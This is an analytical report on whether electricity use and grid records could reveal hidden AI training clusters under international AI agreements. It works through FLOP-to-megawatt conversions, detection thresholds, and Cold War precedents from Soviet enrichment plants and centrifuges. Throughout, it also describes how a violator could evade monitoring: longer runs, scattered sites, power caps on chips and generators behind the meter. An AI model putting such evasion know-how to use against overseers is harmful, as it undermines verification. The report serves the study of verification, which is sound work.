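# Electricity consumption and grid data as indicators of hidden AI compute

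## What would hidden AI compute be, and why might electricity give it away?

Researchers have proposed monitoring electricity use as one way to check whether states comply with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train the most capable AI systems in data centers, large buildings that house computers, on clusters of thousands of specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that work together. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Four of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would forbid training runs above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

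### Declared and undeclared compute

Under a ceiling of this kind, member states declare where their AI chips are, and a verifier makes sure that nobody uses those chips for a forbidden run. Any chips that a state leaves out of its declaration go unchecked.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the claims that a verifier has to confirm: the chips really did the declared work, that work obeyed the rules, the declared clusters did no unreported work, and there are no undeclared clusters, either in part of a known data center or in a building of their own. Together, these claims would rule out any large violation. If a verifier cannot confirm one of them, confirming the others helps little, because a state that intends to cheat will choose the route where it expects the smallest chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this argument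 sets aside a state that spreads small violations over several routes. Koopmanschap and Barten reach much the same view. Of the tasks they examine, they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, though, because chips with known owners can still be at unknown locations, and Epoch AI's catalog of large sites covers only about 15% of the stock.

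Hidden compute can also be spread across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that progress in distributed training, which links distant data centers in a single run, could let twenty sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. In this report, an undeclared data center is therefore a site of any size with AI chips that its owner or state was required to report but did not.

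Who looks for hidden compute depends on what the agreement allows. Wasil and colleagues separate national technical means, which a state can use without the suspected state's permission, from methods that require it, such as inspections. In the nuclear field, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states and, as Baker and colleagues point out, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. A national regulator can search its own territory with legal powers that no foreigner has. Outside researchers can look too, and Epoch AI built its catalog from permits, company documents and satellite images. A domestic regulator can demand electricity meter readings, but a foreign service would have to obtain them by espionage, and a private researcher will usually never see them.

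### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center the same way it reaches a steel mill. A generator produces it, and a transformer beside the power plant raises the voltage so that transmission lines can carry it long distances with small losses. Near the customers, a substation (a fenced yard of transformers and switches) lowers the voltage again. Homes and shops draw from the local distribution network that the substation feeds. A site that needs tens or hundreds of megawatts often exceeds what the local network can supply and needs its own substation, sometimes with a new transmission line. The utility's meter stands at the edge of the site. Beyond the meter, the owner's equipment includes more transformers, batteries that bridge short interruptions, and finally the power supplies inside each server, which feed the chips at around one volt.

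Along this route several organizations other than the data center's owner write things down or build things.

| Step | Record it leaves | Who usually holds it | What a verifier could read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Connection request, in the list of large customers waiting for a connection (the large-load queue) | Utility or grid operator | Megawatts requested, approximate place, planned start |
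| Building | Substation and line works, with their permits | Grid company and planning authority; the works are also visible from above | Location and maximum capacity |
| Running | Meter readings | Utility | Load, often by the hour or quarter-hour |
| National accounting | Electricity statistics | Statistics office or energy ministry | Annual use by sector or region |
| Buying | Power purchase agreement (a long-term contract for a plant's output) | Buyer and seller, sometimes a regulator | Quantity and duration of supply |
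| Company reporting | Energy or sustainability report | The company, often in public | Annual use by the whole firm |

The records also become available at different times. A developer can request a grid connection years before the site runs its first computation, while national statistics come out months after the year they cover. All of the records depend on the site getting its power from the public system, or at least buying it through that system. A generator on the customer's side of the meter can supply a data center without adding to the utility's sales.

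### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and two ratios

Electricity records use two units, and a verifier who confuses them will misjudge a site badly. A megawatt (MW) measures the rate of use at a given moment, which engineers call the load. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a 1 MW load uses in an hour. A data center that draws 10 MW day and night uses 240 MWh a day and 87,600 MWh a year. A factory that draws 40 MW for six hours a day and nothing the rest of the time uses the same amount. The two sites have the same annual total, but a day of hourly meter readings would tell them apart.

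Load factor, the average load divided by the peak load, expresses that difference as one number. The factory averages 10 MW against a peak of 40 MW, so its load factor is 0.25. A data center that averages 9 MW and peaks at 10 MW has a load factor of 0.9. A verifier needs the load factor to compare a record in megawatts, such as a connection request, with one in megawatt-hours, such as a company's annual report.

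The other ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The difference is mostly cooling and conversion losses. If the computers use 10 MW and the whole site uses 13 MW, the PUE is 1.3. A verifier usually knows only the total, and a site with more efficient cooling can run more chips on the same total. If the meter shows 13 MW and the verifier assumes a PUE of 1.3, they will estimate that the computers use 10 MW. If the true PUE is 1.1, the computers use 11.8 MW, and the verifier has missed about 15% of the computing load.

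### Why electricity is an attractive clue

AI chips need power to compute, and a single H100 draws up to 700 watts. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator can therefore prove its chips are idle by cutting their power. Inspectors can confirm this from the site's power draw, provided they also know what generators are on the site. Electricity use is harder to avoid than most other signs of hidden compute. A violator can keep staff numbers low or buy chips through intermediaries, but it has to power the chips for the whole training run, and large runs last for months.

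The power draw is also steady. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the signature as a high, flat load with little difference between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when people go home. They add that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes look similar, so the signature can narrow a search but can't confirm that a site houses AI compute.

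Almost all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. The cooling system has to carry that heat outside. For a site with 10,000 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate both the electrical load and the heat output at about 10 MW. A verifier can therefore measure a site's power use in two ways. If a utility's records show a warehouse drawing a fraction of a megawatt and an infrared image shows megawatts of heat leaving its roof, either the records are wrong or the power comes from somewhere else. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining the two methods because a site that can't be seen from above still needs a power supply.

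Electricity data also has a diplomatic attraction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes it as less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier for the parties to share. Evidence from spies is harder to share because showing it to anyone would often expose the source. Wasil and colleagues, however, expect detailed consumption data to be hard to obtain in the first place. Both can be right, since a utility's records may be easy to share once a verifier has them, but the host state, where the suspected site stands, may decline to hand them over.

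### Who proposed electricity monitoring, and how far they trusted it

Wasil and colleagues made the original proposal in August 2024, when they listed energy monitoring as one of ten verification methods. They described a passive form, in which a state obtains data about another country's grid by espionage, and an active form, in which devices measure activity on the grid. A verifier who knew how much energy reached a data center could then estimate how many operations its chips had performed, and so judge whether the site exceeded the permitted size. They also suggested that at known data centers, consumption above the level implied by the operator's reports might point to an unauthorized training run.

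Wasil and colleagues called the method plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". They thought that coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and they found little existing work that connected energy monitoring to data centers or training. As a precedent, they cited economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration. That shows that electricity totals can cast doubt on an official figure, but not that anyone can use them to find a building. Wasil and colleagues also place energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent. This suits the passive form, but it is harder to see how a foreign state could keep measuring devices on another country's network for long without permission.

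A November 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists "power grid analysis" among the tasks of national intelligence services, along with the use of satellites, human sources and cyber operations. This analysis covers off-grid generation as well as the public grid. To check for undeclared chips in a declared data center, they also suggest comparing its electricity use with what its declared chips should need.

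Scher and Thiergart doubt, though, that monitoring electricity would find secret sites. In an appendix responding to Wasil and colleagues, they argue that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and that this is probably too little to stand out. They allow that detection may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that will spend billions to evade the rules and will accept a slower, costlier run on scattered clusters. In that case, they would rather track chips from the factory onward, since fewer than twenty plants make them. Their objection is much weaker if the state wants one large site.

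Baker and colleagues, who are sometimes grouped with these proposals, contribute the goal of finding undeclared clusters but do not rely on the grid to find them. Their system keeps accounts of AI compute. They considered keeping accounts of electricity instead but rejected this because electricity has so many other uses that a full account would intrude on far more of ordinary life. Their scheme does measure power, using sensors attached to chips in data centers that the verifier already knows about. To find hidden clusters, they rely on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work and checks on where chips go, with satellite images as a supplement.

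The method still attracts interest. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include some monitoring of power consumption and six include satellites. The 2025 draft treaty, the most optimistic of the five, states that large sites need special infrastructure such as transmission lines, and that inspecting a site in person should be straightforward once somebody has noticed anomalous consumption. That is fair for a state that has accepted inspections, but it doesn't address how to decide which consumption is anomalous. The treaty's low monitoring threshold makes that decision harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s, and by Scher and Thiergart's calculation such a cluster uses about as much electricity as eighteen American homes.

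Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position. They write that a utility can see a continuous load of 10 MW on its network but cannot tell from the load's size whether AI chips are using the power. They also classify power monitoring as requiring the utility's cooperation. If the host state is hostile, a foreign verifier would have to start from evidence that anyone can see or buy.

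## How much electricity does a hidden AI cluster need?

A hidden cluster's electrical load depends on the size of the training run, the efficiency of the chips and how long the owner is willing to wait. A verifier who can estimate all three can convert an agreement's limit into megawatts, then judge whether a load of that size would stand out.

### From FLOP to megawatts

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so engineers can express the efficiency of AI hardware as the number of operations it performs per joule. The average power of a training run is then:

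average power = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per joule × duration)

The duration is in seconds and the power in watts.

An H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses this figure to define its unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. Real training runs are slower because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A run's utilization is the fraction of the rated speed it achieves. According to IFP, an American think tank that studied AI infrastructure in 2024, OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 reached 20% and 33%. IFP also calculated that perfect utilization would be 2.5 times better than the best practice of the time, which puts best practice at 40%.

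At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second. If each chip, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.5 kW, the cluster performs about 264 billion operations per joule. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 3.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 105 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one GWh is 1,000 MWh). Over 100 days, that averages 44 MW, enough to supply about 29,000 chips.

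A run ten times as large needs ten times as much of everything:

| Training run | Electricity | Average load over 100 days | H100s | American homes with the same average use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.05 GWh | 0.44 MW | 290 | 360 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.5 GWh | 4.4 MW | 2,900 | 3,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 105 GWh | 44 MW | 29,000 | 36,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,050 GWh | 440 MW | 290,000 | 360,000 |

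The last column assumes that an average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, the figure given in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same formula, that run would need about 530 GWh, or 220 MW for 100 days.

These loads are averages, so a site's grid connection has to be larger. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically use an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that averages 44 MW would have a capacity of roughly 55 to 73 MW.

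The electricity estimate depends on the choice of 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty instead assumes that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast, and reaches 50% utilization, assumptions it calls realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does 2.5 times as much work as in the table. If its power draw stays the same, 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 42 GWh, or about 18 MW for 100 days. A verifier who looks only for a 44 MW load could miss such a site.

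### Why estimates of power per chip differ

Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100s at 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip, while Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Part of the gap is rounding, since Koopmanschap and Barten need only a round number to compare sites that differ in size by factors of ten. The rest depends on how much of the building's power use each figure includes.

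Epoch AI has estimated how much power each layer of equipment adds in a data center at full load. The processors, memory and other parts of a server raise the power to 1.53 times that of the AI chips alone. Network switches and management computers multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. An H100 that draws 700 W would therefore need about 1.07 kW including its share of the server, 1.22 kW including all computing equipment and 1.71 kW including the rest of the site. These figures are rough because Epoch AI calculated the ratios mainly for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a later generation than the H100.

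Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is therefore close to the power of the servers, and Scher and Thiergart's is a little above the power of the computing equipment without cooling. The 1.5 kW in the table corresponds to a site with fairly efficient cooling. A verifier with a meter reading of 44 MW would conclude that the site could hold 44,000 H100s at 1 kW per chip, but only about 26,000 at 1.71 kW.

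Operators can lower the 700 W maximum. *Green500* (2026), a paper on measuring the energy efficiency of a cluster with 336 H100s, describes tests with power limits of 350, 500 and 700 W per chip. A given load can thus come from fewer chips at full power or more chips at reduced power.

Newer hardware needs less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had the computing speed of 1.11 million H100s in late 2026, with 946 MW of computing equipment, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the sites in Epoch AI's catalog, which brings the total to 1.1 kW. With hardware like this, the 10²⁶ row of the table becomes 78 GWh, or 32 MW for 100 days instead of 44 MW.

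Some current hardware is less efficient. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of computing equipment but only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon fills its sites with chips of its own design. The same calculation gives 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, including overheads, and a load of 48 MW. A state that can't obtain the most efficient chips would also need more power for the same run, so a verifier has to know which chips a suspect could have bought.

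### The proposed limits as electrical loads

Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would set the highest limit on training compute, at 10²⁷ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the draft treaty would set it at 10²⁴.

To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within 100 days, a violator with H100s would need 440 MW, more than the output of the 400 MW geothermal plant that, according to IFP, Fervo Energy plans to build in Utah. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take 4.4 MW, about 1% of the plant's output. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the load would be 0.44 MW, less than half of the 1 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten give for large hospitals, hotels and supermarkets with extensive refrigeration.

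The draft treaty sets even lower limits. It would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, and would require monitoring of any run above 10²² FLOP. Over 100 days, runs at these limits would draw 44 kW and 4.4 kW. Three H100s could do the smaller run while drawing about as much power as four homes, so no verifier will find a run of that size by its electricity use.

Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute, in FLOP per second. Such a limit is easier to convert into power, because it fixes the number of chips and the verifier doesn't have to guess how long a run will last. The draft treaty includes an assessment of how hard clusters of various sizes are to find, and these sizes happen to closely match the proposed speed limits.

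| Proposed limit on one cluster | H100s | Load at 1.5 kW per chip | Finding a cluster of this size, according to the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (draft treaty, monitoring) | 16 | 24 kW | Likely to be challenging |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (*A Narrow Path*, license) | 100 | 150 kW | May become quite difficult below this size |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (*Keep the Future Human*, license) | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Unclear |
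| 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (*A Narrow Path*, ban) | 10,000 | 15 MW | Likely to be relatively easy |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second (*Keep the Future Human*, ban) | 100,000 | 150 MW | Easy |

The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100s, which use about as much electricity as a shop. The threshold is meant to make a violation slow, whether or not anyone can detect the cluster. Under the treaty's assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, those times would be 18 days and five years.

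A somewhat larger cluster is a harder case for a verifier. Reaching the strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes about 120 H100s on the treaty's assumptions and 290 on those of the first table, with loads of roughly 0.2 and 0.4 MW. Far too many ordinary customers draw that much power for the load alone to reveal the cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this threshold on a single study, in which a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that an intelligence service might do better. Calculations of power demand alone give no sharp boundary, but they show that the highest training limit, 1,000 times the lowest, corresponds to a load that needs its own power plant, while the lowest corresponds to a load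 that an ordinary business might have.

### Trading time for power

A violator can reduce the load by making the run longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 105 GWh of electricity however long it lasts, but the average load is 146 MW over 30 days, 44 MW over 100 days and 4 MW over three years.

Commercial developers have reasons not to wait that long. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 MW for 95 days. IFP argues that once a run would take more than about 14 months, a developer does better by starting later with improved chips and software. Stretching GPT-4's run to 14 months would cut the computing speed it needed by a factor of 4.4. Perfect utilization, which is nearly impossible in practice, would bring the total reduction to a factor of 11. Lengthening a 10²⁶ FLOP run from 100 days to 14 months cuts the load from 44 MW to about 10 MW, which is about where Koopmanschap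 and Barten expect detection to become harder.

A verifier shouldn't treat 14 months as a ceiling on the length of a hidden run, though. IFP assumes a developer that has competitors and can buy better chips next year. Under an agreement that tracks new chips and restricts research, a hidden project gains much less by waiting to start, so it has less reason to keep its run short. A state that wants a capability within five years, rather than before a rival's next product launch, could plan for a run of two or three years.

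A slower run requires the site to stay secret for longer, despite staff turnover and possible inspections. It also uses just as much electricity in total, so the tactic works less well against a verifier who compares energy use over several years than against one who looks for a high load at a single moment.

### How better chips and algorithms shrink the load

AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to current estimates in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The load for a fixed number of operations therefore falls by about 29% a year, from 44 MW to 31 MW after one year and 16 MW after three.

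This trend describes leading chips. Data centers also hold older ones, so their efficiency can improve more slowly. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) still ranked the H100 among the most efficient chips. At 40% a year, efficiency would nearly double in two years. Colossus 2 needs 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.71 kW for an H100 with the overheads that Epoch AI assumes at full load, which makes it about 1.5 times as efficient.

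Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. The electricity needed for 10²⁶ FLOP stays the same, but a developer can achieve more with it. The draft treaty assumes that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI stresses that the data are weak, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

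The table below starts from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days on H100s and applies the 40% hardware trend in every column. The last two columns also assume that algorithms improve by a factor of three or ten each year.

| Years later | Same number of operations | Same capability, algorithms 3 times better each year | Same capability, algorithms 10 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 MW | 44 MW | 44 MW |
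| 1 | 31 MW | 10 MW | 3.1 MW |
| 2 | 22 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.22 MW |
| 3 | 16 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.016 MW |

On the slower estimate of algorithmic progress, a load equal to a small power plant's output would fall to that of a large shop in three years. On the faster estimate, it would fall below the load of 16 H100s today. Centrifuges similarly reduced the large power demand of uranium enrichment, making it much less conspicuous.

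The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It is based on how little compute later models have needed to match the scores of earlier ones, which is close to the situation of a violator trying to reproduce an existing capability. The figure of 60 depends on weights that its author assigned by judgment, and the median of the same data is about 16.

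There is also evidence that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress. The research group MIT FutureTech reports in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that help more as compute grows. Most of the innovations it tested brought small gains that did not depend on scale, and together these gains came to less than a factor of ten. If that is right, a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips can't rely on the improvements the largest developers get, and the last column of the table is too pessimistic from the verifier's point of view.

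If algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ after about two years, and to 10²⁴ after about four, to keep covering the same capability. With each drop, the verifier would have to detect a load a tenth as large, one row up in the first table. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms. Its tracking of new chips would also help, because a hidden site that couldn't get new hardware would have to keep using the chips it had when the agreement began, at their original efficiency. How fast the load shrinks therefore depends partly on how well these measures work.

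### The largest known sites of 2026

The biggest declared data centers, by contrast, need more and more power. According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, and since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. In late 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's catalog was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 MW. With cooling and other overheads, Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 GW at full load.

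The 96 sites in the catalog have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The smallest sites have less than 50 MW, so a 44 MW cluster of 29,000 H100s would be near the bottom of the list. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and the cluster would account for 0.15% of that.

The declared sites are large enough to complete most forbidden runs quickly. At 40% utilization, and if the work divides well across the whole site, Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days. A hidden cluster of 2,900 H100s would need 100 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

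## Has electricity data exposed hidden facilities before?

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts used electricity to study secret Soviet plants that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Gaseous diffusion, the first industrial enrichment process, needed so much power that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could estimate one plant's consumption to within about 10% without meter readings. Gas centrifuges, which replaced it, use too little power for this method to work. Cryptocurrency mines resemble a hidden AI cluster more closely than enrichment plants do, because their computers run day and night, much as AI chips do. They also show that many innocent sites can have the same electrical profile.

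### The Urals power grid

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division describes how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply of atomic plants in the Urals. A plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the power it consumes, so estimating the power was also a way to estimate how much material the Soviet Union could make.

The CIA already knew of three sites: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a gaseous-diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a closed complex of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. It did not know how much power any of them drew. One group of analysts tried to work out how much electricity went to atomic work by estimating what the region generated and subtracting what its ordinary users consumed. Reeves, who had once controlled the Boston area's power supply, instead traced the power stations and transmission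 lines around each site. Senior managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever give a reliable figure.

The Soviet government treated electricity in the Urals as a secret. Censors checked every published article, and foreigners could visit only a few cities. The CIA could get only two serious studies of the whole network, both written for the German general staff in 1944.

In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room in *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. The photograph showed a diagram of the regional grid on the wall behind the staff. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges, but the pattern of lines was still visible.

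Reeves first had to work out which part of the diagram stood for which place. He recognized the Kama hydroelectric station because its connections matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. According to press reports, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation and follow other lines from it. In 1957, a British delegation had counted five generators at one of the region's power stations and eight at another, which matched the symbols on the diagram.

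The most revealing clue was the length of a power line. Soviet journals had reported two lines from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the diagram showed only one arriving there. A commemorative book on electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. Both lines went there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the whole power station existed to supply the two atomic sites.

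By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, eleven reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He finished in April 1959. Three months later a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed two of the three sites.

| Site | Reeves's estimate, April 1959 | What the U-2 photographs showed |
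|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk (uranium enrichment) | 1,000 MW, ±15% | The estimate was about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym (plutonium) | 150 MW, ±30% | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura (purpose unknown) | Up to 100 MW | The expected substations, at a site that built and stored nuclear weapons |

The 10% is the difference between two CIA estimates, since nobody in Washington ever had a reading from the plant's meter. Lowenhaupt was also describing a success of his own office. However, the photographs were independent evidence, and Reeves had made his estimate before they were taken.

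The CIA knew or suspected all three locations before he began, so he did not discover a hidden site. His work showed how large the sites were. At Nizhnyaya Tura, where the CIA did not know what the site was for, he could put an upper limit on the power but could not tell that it made weapons.

Reeves also worked without help from the utility, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider such help necessary for power monitoring. He could do so partly because the load was enormous. A later CIA report based on reconnaissance photographs estimated the generating capacity of the Urals at 6,500 MW. The enrichment plant's roughly 900 MW would have taken about a seventh of that. Ten high-voltage lines supplied the plant. Construction on this scale was bound to leave traces in the trade press, which reported new power stations with pride.

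The method would have missed a smaller load, because Reeves's estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk had a margin of error of ±150 MW. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days on H100s needs 44 MW, less than a third of that margin. The largest AI data centers of 2026 draw about as much power as the Soviet plant did, so a similar reconstruction could plausibly work for a site of that size. It would not find a cluster near most of the proposed limits on training.

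Reconstructing the grid was also a substitute for aerial photographs, which the CIA would have preferred. In CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls a proposal to fly a bomber over the Urals, which Secretary of State Dean Acheson rejected in December 1949. Lowenhaupt was convinced that good photographs of an enrichment plant would show how much electricity and cooling water it used. Photographs did show this in 1959, more directly than months of work with newspapers and journals had.

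### Why the method fails for centrifuges

In a diffusion plant, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 cross slightly more easily because they are about 1% lighter. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio from about 0.007 to 9, a factor of roughly 1,280. At 1.004 per stage, this takes about 1,800 stages, each of which needs its own compression.

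A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube at very high speed, so the heavier molecules collect at the wall. Each stage improves the ratio of lighter to heavier molecules by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and even early machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

Engineers measure an enrichment plant's output in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium with how far it is enriched. The World Nuclear Association's reference page *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU for diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges, an electricity saving of about 98%. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, claims a saving of 95%.

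Older centrifuges are less efficient, but a state that builds a secret plant may have nothing better. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) examines the P-2, a Pakistani design. Each machine draws 200 watts and produces 5 SWU a year, so it uses 350 kWh per SWU, a seventh of what diffusion uses. A plant with 1,000 of them could make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year.

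| Process | Electricity per SWU | Average load for the output of 1,000 P-2 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 1,400 kW |
| P-2 centrifuges | 350 kWh | 200 kW |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kWh | 30 kW |

The P-2 plant would cover about 500 square meters. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on a plant of similar size that produces enough material for one bomb a year, fits in a high-school cafeteria and can run on a single diesel generator. By contrast, Kemp writes, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

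Efficiency explains only part of that contrast. By the arithmetic in the table, a diffusion plant with the same small output would draw 1.4 MW, not much more than a large hospital. But it would still need well over a thousand stages, so building one that small makes little sense. With centrifuges, a state can build as much capacity as it wants and add more later. The same is true of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container, and a developer can connect any number of such groups. A verifier therefore can't assume that a hidden AI project will be as large as well-known commercial sites.

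Reeves could not have detected even a large centrifuge plant. If modern centrifuges had replaced the diffusion equipment at Verkh Neyvinsk and produced the same amount, the load would have fallen from about 900 MW to less than 20 MW, far below his margin of error. The load needed for a given AI capability could see an equivalent drop sooner. If hardware follows the trend used earlier and algorithms improve threefold each year, that load falls by a factor of about 70 in three years.

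Centrifuges also produce too little heat to stand out. Wood and colleagues put a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a restaurant or canteen, and a diffusion plant at 10,000. They conclude that infrared imaging can't detect a centrifuge plant. Habib's small plant comes to 400 watts per square meter, still a twenty-fifth of the diffusion figure.

On this measure, a data center is closer to the old plants than to the new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW AI facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, which gives 5,000 watts per square meter. An infrared image could therefore help confirm that a suspicious building holds power-intensive equipment, even if its total load is too small to stand out on the grid.

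Other physical traces of centrifuges are just as weak. The gas in the pipes is mostly below atmospheric pressure, so little leaks out. Wood and colleagues say sensors can't detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away. Habib calculates that magnetic fields from the motors of a 1,000-machine plant would be detectable at 0.5 to 3 km in the best case, and at much shorter distances if metal casings shield the motors. Either method might confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but a verifier would need some other reason to go there.

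Kemp (2014) uses the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help and that detecting a secret program is "enormously difficult". If so, controls on technology will not be enough, and policy has to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. The claim about building without foreign help does not carry over to AI, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, but the claim about detection might if the clusters that matter become small enough.

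### How the secret enrichment plants came to light

Iran worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years. According to Wood and colleagues, sources outside government revealed the program in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, both at Natanz. Habib credits an Iranian opposition group with identifying the location, and argues that satellite images could show such a plant in detail only once somebody knew roughly where to look.

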